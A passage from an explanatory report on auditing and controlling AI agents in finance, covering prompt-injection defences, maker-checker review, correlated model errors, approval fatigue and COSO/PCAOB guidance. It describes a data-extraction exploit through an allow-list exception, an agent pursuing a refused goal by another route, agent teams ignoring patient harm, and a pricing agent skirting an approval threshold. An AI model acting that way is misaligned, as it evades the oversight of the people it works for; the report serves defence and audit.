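Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. According to Jing, it reported an attack success rate of 2.07 percent on AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection test, with 69.79 percent utility, roughly the share of tasks the agent completed. The unfinished 30 percent would matter to a finance manager, though some of those tasks might have failed without the shield. Task Shield's check is also harder to audit than a spending limit, because an auditor can verify whether a payment exceeds $10,000 but needs some judgment to decide whether a change to bank details contributes to "deal with the supplier mail".

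Some vendors now offer fixed limits. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available since June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison welcomes the feature because the restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. But Lockdown Mode is designed to stop data from leaving, so a company would need other rules to protect its supplier records from being altered.

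Fixed rules can have gaps too. Anthropic limited which web addresses Claude's chat product could visit, but an exception in the rule let the researcher Ayush Paul extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reported this in July 2026, after Anthropic had removed the exception. Removing it blocked every attack that depended on it, whereas training a model to resist one attack may not protect it against a reworded version.

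An auditor therefore has to review a gate's exceptions and trusted lists as well as its main rules. Each entry needs an owner, a reason and a next review date, just as an account does. The auditor should also check who currently controls any outside address on these lists. At Salesforce, that check would have found the expired site before the researchers did.

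## Who can independently check an agent's work: another agent or a person?

A policy gate can block a payment to an unconfirmed bank account, but it can't verify whether a consultant did the work billed on a $9,000 invoice. For decisions like this, which require judgment, companies often use a maker-checker arrangement, in which one party prepares a transaction and another must approve it before it takes effect. If the invoice company's agent is the maker, the checker could be an employee or a second agent.

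### What a checker needs

A checker needs information that didn't come from the maker. In the timber fraud, the employee who released the payment had no independent information about the bank account, because she relied on the record that the agent had changed. A phone call to the supplier would have provided it.

The checker also needs separate incentives. If the maker's manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday, the checker's bonus shouldn't depend on clearing it. She also needs the power to refuse, which means the payment stops when she says no and nobody punishes her for it.

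Refusing an agent's request has to block the outcome as well as the particular method the agent proposed. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several of an agent's permission requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. At the invoice company, an employee's refusal of a bank transfer should also stop the agent from paying the supplier by company card.

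A second agent with the same model, instructions and files has very little information that the first lacks. If the maker relies on an outdated procedure, the checker will probably rely on it too, and a forged letter that fools one may fool both. The company can make the check more independent by giving the checker different sources, such as the warehouse's scans and the signed contract, and no access to the supplier mailbox. It should also withhold the maker's written explanation from the checker, since the explanation could contain text from the letter. But if one engineer writes both sets of instructions, any misunderstanding of company policy will end up in both.

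Agents' incentives are harder to compare with people's. An agent has no bonus and can't spend a bribe, so some of the usual reasons for separating duties don't apply. But separating duties also relies on the fear of being caught, and there is little reason to expect that fear to restrain an agent. Two copies of a model can also make the same bad decision without conspiring.

Giving a checker the power to refuse is easy, because a gate can hold every payment until the checker approves it. The checker is less certain to use this power, because models rarely stopped when they should have in the data-analysis tests described earlier.

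### How much does a second checker add?

The value of a second checker depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

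p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each checker misses 5 percent, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices are wrong:

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Wrong invoices that get through | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.9 | 71% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 4.2 | 58% |
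| 0.5 | 2.6% | 5.3 | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 10 | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many wrong invoices get through as with independent checkers. A manager who multiplied 5 percent by 5 percent would expect one bad payment every two months but get about ten in that time. The second checker still halves the number a single checker would let through, which may be worth the cost of running it.

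### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, although fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

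Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, which for k judges with average correlation φ is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). By this formula, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. The comparable figures for human judges on three sets of sentences were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people's errors also overlapped, but less.

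Many of these sentences are ambiguous, and some of the models were old when Kohli tested them. Gorbett and colleagues used claims with definite answers and found a lower correlation, about 0.25, between the written answers of 15 openly available models. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the average pair of models both accepted 13.3 percent of false claims.

Buying the checker from a different developer may do little to stop it from accepting the same false claims as the agent. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that rate rose slightly. Lowering the correlation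 helped less than it might have because the probes were wrong so often that many errors would have coincided even if they were uncorrelated.

The same remedy could help the invoice company more if its checkers are accurate. With a 5 percent miss rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses by about a quarter. But the company can't tell how independent a model is from the vendor's name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. They also found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so switching to two better models may not make the checkers more independent.

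None of these studies used invoices, so the company should measure how often its two agents miss the same errors. It could give both agents 300 invoices with known errors. If each agent misses 5 percent, the company should expect both to miss fewer than one of the same invoices if their misses are independent, and about eight if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. The company could ask both agents, separately, whether "this invoice matches the order" and whether "this invoice does not match the order". If both agents accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The check exposed 30 to 78 percent of shared errors in models' written answers on three datasets, after the same adjustment for saying yes. It can't expose two agents that consistently give the same wrong answer.

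### When several agents share the work

Agents in a team may not check at all, because each may assume that the problem belongs to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

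Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another job.

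The researchers had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Team members who noticed a problem outside their own part of the work sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to others, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the scores was weaker on the news task.

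Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the system's safety requirements and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole result and allowed to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and nearly did so on the news task for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

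The invoice company might divide the five payment duties among several agents because that is how it divides them among employees. The agent that records deliveries could then notice a suspicious bank change and not report it, because supplier records aren't its job. To prevent this, the company could make somebody responsible for the whole payment.

But a conflict matrix forbids a lead that can change anything. Such a lead could correct a bad supplier record, but it could also create one and pay that supplier. A safer version would let the lead see every step and stop a payment but not edit or release one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that version, and all their teams used Claude models, so the company would have to try it on its own work.

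### Should auditors accept a second agent as a checker?

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists comparison across independent models as one of five approaches to checking AI, along with human review, performance tests, continuous monitoring and outside validation. The case for comparing models is mainly practical, because a second model can examine all 10,000 invoices, including the ones no employee has time to open. It will catch some errors even if it misses some of the same ones as the agent that did the work.

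*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that having one agent act and another review gives weaker guarantees than using two people, because agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and the same malicious text may fool both. It advises companies against relying on agents to review one another as a primary safeguard, and favors human review, limits enforced by hardware, or mathematical proof that software obeys a rule. Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that they disclose. Their argument is based on how models are built, but the measured correlations support it.

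COSO asks for *independent* models, and Gekker and colleagues doubt that companies can get them, so the two positions are closer than they look. COSO's position would gain support if two agents rarely missed the same errors on a company's own invoices, and if this held after model updates and against attackers who had prepared for both agents. Gekker and colleagues' position would gain support if the agents often missed the same errors, or if a trial showed that employees with a normal workload caught more of the maker's errors than a second agent did.

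COSO's approach also includes comparing the agent's output with a fixed algorithm. The company already has one, the three-way match, for invoices with an order and a receipt. Its code can be wrong, but a letter can't change its result, and it shares no training data with the agent. The second agent is more useful for invoices that the match can't check, such as the consultant's.

### Do people check any better?

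Gekker and colleagues' comparison assumes that the human reviewer pays attention. Programmers have been approving agents' actions for longer than most finance departments have, and their record is poor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the programming agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure.

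Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's automatic model-based check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

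The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, because they approved nearly everything. They were nearly independent of the model. The published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the model's, much lower than the figures for pairs of models.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code or money. An accountant whose name is on a payment might take more care. But after approving a hundred correct payments, she might also approve a wrong one out of habit.

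Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence, could further weaken human review. An agent that asks to do something implies that the action is part of the job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

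People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven actions that went too far. In another group, a model approved routine actions and sent ten to participants for approval, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked only 53.9 percent of the seven, even though they had fewer requests to consider. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so they blocked less than either of the other groups.

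Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would want. The study also didn't separate automation bias from other reasons for approving. But it shows that people can still approve actions that a model has correctly flagged for review.

### What the approval screen tells the reviewer

People make poor approval decisions partly because requests often don't show what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). An agent might ask a programmer to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

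A request that says only "Update supplier 2208" doesn't give the reviewer enough information to check the change. The invoice company's approval screen should show the old and new account numbers, the document that prompted the change, and whether anyone has phoned the supplier. The company's software should take these facts from its own records, because a reviewer who used the agent's summary would again be relying on the agent they are checking.

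*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the 21 systems fully combined low user effort, formally grounded rules and deterministic enforcement. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent permission requests and review by a model they could barely see or control.

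Michael and Roesner also found that the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot didn't always make Claude ask for approval. Claude created an email draft without asking, and the technical record marked the action as not requiring approval. Anthropic may have changed this since the tests in May and June 2026, but an auditor should still confirm that such a setting works by triggering the action herself rather than accepting a screenshot of the setting.

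### How many approvals can people manage?

If the agent takes four actions for each of 10,000 invoices over 20 working days, it takes 2,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take 16.7 hours, slightly more than two people work in an eight-hour day. Thirty seconds is hardly enough to read an invoice, let alone compare it with a contract.

The company could instead require approval only above a risk threshold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Another option is to let the agent work and review a sample afterwards. For a company with 500 payments a month over $10,000 and 40 changes of bank details, the workload might be:

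| Method | Items a month | Time per item | Hours a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40,000 | 30 seconds | 333 | Reviewers stop reading |
| Approve above a threshold | 540 | 5 minutes | 45 | Nobody sees errors below the threshold |
| Review a random sample afterwards | 300 | 5 minutes | 25 | The money may be gone |

With approval by threshold, reviewers have ten times as long for each decision and still spend far less time overall. Making each decision more substantial may also help. Anthropic's users reject 3 percent of individual requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

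Changes to the threshold also need controls. In COSO's example, an agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested level and no policy exception applies. Changing that level requires approval from several people and a check of a sample afterwards. Confidence is a weak criterion by itself because an agent can be confidently wrong. Dollar limits have a weakness too, since a fraudster who knows about a $10,000 limit can avoid it by sending invoices for $9,000.

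Later review can catch some of those. If 1 percent of payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 should contain about three, enough to show a problem but not to find the rest. The company will learn more if it also reviews unusual cases, such as several invoices from one supplier just under the limit.

Employees can review an agent's work after it acts but before the company pays. Gekker and colleagues suggest that agents could take tentative actions, which the system reverses if a person later refuses them. Many invoices aren't due for 30 days, so the agent could enter them and schedule the payments while employees examine the sample. The company would then lose no money on the errors they find. It would still need prior approval for urgent transfers and anything else it couldn't reverse.

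### What counts as evidence of a review?

An auditor who wants to rely on the finance manager's review needs to know what he looked at, what he compared it with and what would have made him refuse. A log entry showing that he clicked "approve" at 10:42 doesn't include any of this.

According to COSO, a company is relying on AI if the AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them using only the AI's output. The company then needs records of the prompt, settings and model version, a reason for the size and choice of any sample, and evidence of how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching herself, for all the entries or a sample, and documents her work, the company isn't relying on the AI in the same way and may need less evidence about it.

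For the $9,000 consulting invoice, good evidence would include the contract the reviewer opened and a note of whom she asked about the work and what they answered, so that the auditor could repeat the check. The auditor would also look at refusals. If a reviewer handles 540 items a month and has never questioned one, the agent may be excellent, but the auditor can't tell that from the approvals alone. The auditor should also check that the reviewer can't change the agent's settings, since COSO wants companies to separate that ability from the authority to approve the agent's output.

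The most direct test of a reviewer is to copy Anthropic's experiment and plant wrong invoices among the real ones. If she catches all of 20 planted errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that she misses no more than 14 percent of such errors. If she catches all of 60, that limit falls to 5 percent. The company should spread the planted invoices over several months and put some at the end of a long day, when she is most likely to approve without reading. It should also set the gate to block payment on them in case she approves one.

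## What do standard-setters and auditors now ask of companies that deploy agents?

Binding rules support an auditor who asks the invoice company to prove that somebody reviewed an agent's payment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess its controls, and the PCAOB's standards require auditors to test the controls they rely on, whether a person or software performs them. But those rules don't specify whether an agent needs its own login or which of its actions the company must log. Most of the detailed advice on these questions comes from COSO and the accounting firms, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

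### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) builds on its earlier guidance for software bots and covers both agents and simpler AI tools. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes COSO's 2013 framework as the one companies most commonly use to evaluate control over financial reporting. Deloitte advises treating the new document as an extension of that framework, not as "a prescriptive rulebook". A company can therefore depart from the new guidance without breaking a rule, though its auditor may well ask what it does instead.

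Generative AI can sound certain when it is wrong, so COSO tells companies to treat its output as a claim that needs validation. If the invoice company's agent reports that a timber supplier has changed banks, somebody needs to phone the supplier to confirm it. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to notice. Filing a delivery note therefore needs less checking than changing a supplier's account number.

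Controls over program changes also have to cover more than code. COSO wants companies to treat models, their settings and the indexes they search as "configuration items", restricting who can change them and documenting the approval of each change. Prompts need the same treatment, with a version history and a way to restore an old version. In the earlier case of the $45,000 consulting invoice, the agent made a mistake because it was reading an outdated procedure. A formal process for updating its index might have prevented this by requiring someone to remove the old procedure when the policy changed.

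For processes with a significant impact, COSO also suggests keeping a "bill of materials" that an auditor could use to investigate a decision. It would include logs of prompts and outputs, the model version, its settings and any plugins.

Changes by vendors are harder to control. COSO wants companies to reassess risk before a significant change affects their operations. They can only do that if the vendor warns them, so they may need a contract that requires notice. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a vendor's update made a tool worse at reading contracts. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the legal team restored the old version within 24 hours. That was quick, but the invoice company's agent could process 30,000 invoices between quarterly checks.

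COSO also says that the person who configures an AI system should not approve its output. Otherwise, an engineer could raise an agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $50,000 and then approve a $45,000 payment to a friend.

This rule is narrower than the conflict matrix. A company that separated only the engineer from the approver could still have an agent that both creates suppliers and pays them. The guidance leaves ordinary segregation of duties in business systems to existing guidance, but stresses that those controls are still necessary. It also warns that an agent can create new conflicts by the way it routes work.

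COSO wants a company to first decide whether a job needs generative AI, because ordinary automation is sometimes more reliable. For instance, the invoice company doesn't need a language model to compare three numbers, but it may want one to read a consultant's contract.

### When does a company rely on AI?

Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. The company isn't relying on the AI if an employee repeats the AI's work on all the items or a sample.

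The exception for samples leaves a gap, because COSO's example doesn't specify how large the sample must be. Suppose the finance manager redoes five of the agent's 10,000 matches and approves the rest. On a literal reading, he isn't relying on the agent, even though he hasn't checked the other 9,995.

*Artificial Intelligence*, an article by another accounting firm, BDO, instead describes reliance as depending on the output without "sufficiently" repeating or independently validating the work. Five matches would hardly be sufficient, so the manager would be relying on the agent. BDO attributes this wording to COSO, whose definition doesn't contain it, but BDO's version is the safer test for an auditor.

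The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, issued advice for auditors in October 2026. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the AICPA also advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI, either directly in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business. For example, a sales agent that grants discounts affects reported revenue even if the accounting department uses no AI. The same document covers auditors' own use of AI, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*.

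Management may not know whether the company uses AI. CAQ (2026), a publication from the Center for Audit Quality, warns of "invisible AI" inside everyday business software and of tools that employees use outside approved channels. An auditor who only asks the finance manager could therefore get a sincere but incorrect "no".

### Tolerance ranges instead of pass or fail

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change because agents will sometimes make mistakes. A company could set acceptable ranges for measures such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and how often the model changes, instead of using a single pass-or-fail test. COSO presents this under the heading "Looking ahead", so it is more a forecast than a recommendation for this year's audit.

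Tolerance ranges suit some errors better than others. The invoice company might accept its agent assigning 1 percent of invoices to the wrong expense category, since someone can correct those later. But it has no reason to accept any payments to unconfirmed bank accounts, because a policy gate can block them.

A company's own error tolerance also doesn't determine whether it has a material weakness. Suppose management accepts wrong payments on 2 percent of invoices. At the average of $2,000 per invoice, those payments total $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, just below the $5 million materiality threshold. A few unusually large invoices among the errors would push the total over the threshold while the agent stayed within its tolerance. The auditor would still have to judge how large an error could reasonably occur.

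### What accounting firms tell their clients

KPMG, PwC and BDO have each published advice on AI in financial processes. All three sell audits or advice on controls, so they benefit when companies decide they need more of either. None of the three publications tests whether its recommendations reduce errors or fraud.

They differ most in how much detail they give on three practical matters. One is orchestration software, which splits a job into steps and assigns them to agents, as the directing agent did in the earlier example.

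| Firm | Shared accounts | Orchestration software | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | They can weaken the audit trail | It can merge duties that used to be separate, so define each agent's role, tools and place in the sequence | Make actions traceable, and ask how the company keeps and reviews logs |
| PwC Netherlands | Give each agent a unique identity instead | Its rules affect agents' behaviour, so changes need testing and approval | Logs may show which tool an agent used without explaining why |
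| BDO | Not discussed | Include it in IT general controls where relevant | Not discussed |

In the PwC advice, *When AI agents interact with each other*, de Boer (2026) argues that traditional IT general controls remain necessary but can miss problems that arise from agents' behaviour. In one of her examples, a pricing agent keeps approving discounts just below the level that requires permission. Each discount complies with the policy, so only someone looking at the pattern would suspect that the agent is avoiding the control. She recommends automatic alerts for such patterns, and for cases where one agent repeatedly overrides another that is supposed to check it.

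De Boer's advice on human approval is stricter than COSO's. She classes financial postings as high-impact decisions that a person should approve in advance, whereas COSO's example lets an agent post entries automatically if it passes a tested threshold. Applying de Boer's rule to every invoice would require 10,000 approvals a month, enough to cause serious approval fatigue. COSO's approach is more practical for routine invoices, provided that independent checks such as the three-way match still apply.

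BDO thinks auditors should extend the existing categories of general control to whichever AI components matter, and that no new categories are needed. Those components may include the model, the systems that feed it data, and the agents themselves. For business software, the firm considers it crucial to ask whether the company's existing access reviews cover its agents.

What auditors ask of a company may depend on how its agent connects to the software. BDO distinguishes agents built into the software, outside agents that use its screens, and "headless" agents that connect to it without using the screens. At the invoice company, an agent that uses the screens might log in as an employee, so the review would list the employee and miss the agent. A built-in agent might have no separate account, so the auditor would have to look for it in the software's settings.

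### Agents that come with the software

A company that turns on an agent built into a vendor's software depends partly on the vendor's controls. Auditors usually learn about those controls from a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the service provider's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents, and that companies may not be able to rely much on a vendor's controls to ensure that its AI's output is accurate.

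The invoice company's vendor might have a clean SOC 1 report showing that only authorized programmers can change the accounting software. That doesn't establish whether the built-in agent reads invoices correctly or whether the vendor tests it after changing the model. KPMG advises checking that the report's control objectives explicitly cover the AI risks. If the vendor gets its model from another company, the customer may need a report on that company too.

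These reports also list controls that the vendor expects its customers to perform. KPMG expects these controls, performed by people at the customer, to matter more as vendors add AI. For example, the vendor might assume that an employee of the customer checks every change of bank details. If the invoice company introduced the agent so that no employee would have to do this, neither company would do the check.

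KPMG says AI certifications can help a company assess a vendor's governance, but generally don't directly address the risks that matter to control over financial reporting.

### What is binding, and what is still advice?

The PCAOB has recently changed its binding standards on electronic evidence, but the changes don't specifically address AI. According to CalCPA, the professional association for California's accountants, the amendments apply to audits of calendar year 2026 and require auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information to include IT general controls where applicable. An auditor who relies on a list of payments that an agent prepared may therefore have to test who could change the systems behind that list.

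Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of letters to the PCAOB listed AI and private equity's role in accounting among the most urgent issues. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the board revised its agendas for standards, research and rules after that consultation. An agenda item doesn't change what auditors must do until the board adopts a standard.

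In 2025, the PCAOB's staff spoke to more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors that oversee a company's auditor. PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026) reports that these chairs increasingly want their auditors' views on how AI may affect financial reporting and existing controls. The document gives the staff's views and isn't a rule.

The SEC's accounting staff have also avoided setting detailed requirements. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, said in June 2026 that the technology was changing too fast for anything "prescriptive or definitive" (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He said the staff might issue reminders within months, and pointed companies to existing frameworks such as COSO's. One of his concerns was that companies now encourage employees at all levels to experiment with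 AI, whereas only a small, appropriate group of people used to be able to change financial systems.

Standard-setters have a reasonable case for waiting to write specific rules. A rule requiring companies to log an agent's reasoning, for example, might produce a lot of text that doesn't reliably explain the agent's actions. But without specific rules, two companies can give similar agents very different controls, and each auditor has to decide whether the evidence is enough.

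NIST has begun adapting its control catalogue to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular technology, with separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a project about how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies but generally voluntary for private companies.

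The guidance from auditors' professional bodies is voluntary too. The IIA, one of COSO's five sponsors, recommends that a person be responsible for each automated login. ISACA has published an argument in its professional journal for putting less weight on periodic access reviews, but the article isn't a standard.

Some financial supervisors outside the United States hold individual managers responsible. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says that the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, Australia's banking and insurance supervisor, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. This is his summary, not the regulators' wording. The UK regime binds banks, but it is a general rule about managers' responsibilities that predates AI agents. It could identify who must answer for a bad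 payment without specifying which permissions the agent should have had.

### What do companies actually do?

According to a survey published by Illumio and covered in news reports in October 2026, 70 percent of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 percent could audit every action. The survey sampled 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

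According to Zorz's article, the first figure, 70 percent, is the share of companies that now let AI make decisions and take actions that needed a person's approval the year before. A company could be in that group because its AI closes routine security alerts, even if a person still approves every payment.

Together, the two figures point to a problem. If 70 percent have delegated such decisions and 51 percent can't audit every action, between 21 and 51 percent must be in both groups.

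Respondents were much more confident when the question was vaguer. Zorz reports that 84 percent claimed they could see how AI systems access data and systems. An auditor should therefore pick one of the agent's actions and ask the company to trace it, instead of asking whether the company can see what its agents do.

According to Lagonsin, 76 percent of the organizations surveyed had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, though some of these may have been minor. The most common of those he lists, at 35 percent, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. More seriously, 26 percent said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 24 percent said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorized action.

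The survey also found that 26 percent were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, though these companies may not have done so. An agent with that power might be able to give itself payment rights.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only 25 percent included an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Some of the others may define permitted actions but rank two other controls higher. Nandakumara told Zorz that companies find it hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software that limits which systems can connect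 to each other. The conclusion is still plausible, since the invoice company could easily give its pilot payment rights for a demonstration and not remove them afterward.

Other surveys also suggest that companies lack basic records, although security vendors published several of them:

- A Palo Alto Networks report found that 40 percent of organizations struggle to retrace agents' actions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*.
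- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half of the security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorized to do. Okta also found companies relying on shared credentials with broad permissions, which KPMG and PwC advise against.
- Cequence, working with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, reported that 94 percent of enterprises trusted that their agents did not have excessive access, but only 33 percent enforced this.

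Companies can look reckless or cautious about AI depending on what a survey asks. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. A month earlier, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 77 percent of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval. Both can be true, because a company may let an agent act alone on some tasks and still be nervous about others. Neither figure shows how many companies let an agent send money.

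### From survey answers to audit findings

A security manager's survey report of an unauthorized action is weaker evidence than an audit finding, because nobody has verified the report or measured the action's effect on the company's figures. An agent that opened a confidential file may have caused a serious privacy problem without creating any risk of error in the accounts. If the agent could also change supplier records, its access might be a material weakness.

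The AI-related failings CalCPA describes from PCAOB inspections concern auditors' own tools rather than companies' agents. Audit firms used AI to search for unusual accounting entries without documenting how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they had dealt with false alarms. The missing documentation counts as a deficiency even if the AI's results were correct. The internal audit of commission payments described earlier did examine a company's agents, but outsiders can't check its findings because the company is unnamed.

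Inspectors could also discourage useful checks. According to CalCPA, one PCAOB board member warned that they might demand so much documentation that an AI-assisted test would cost more to defend than a manual sample. The invoice company could face the same problem if its auditor wanted a full record of the agent's work on every $40 mismatch. COSO recommends documenting each process in proportion to its significance, with enough detail to show what was evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. Under that advice, the invoice company would keep much fuller records of the 40 monthly changes to bank details than of routine delivery notes.
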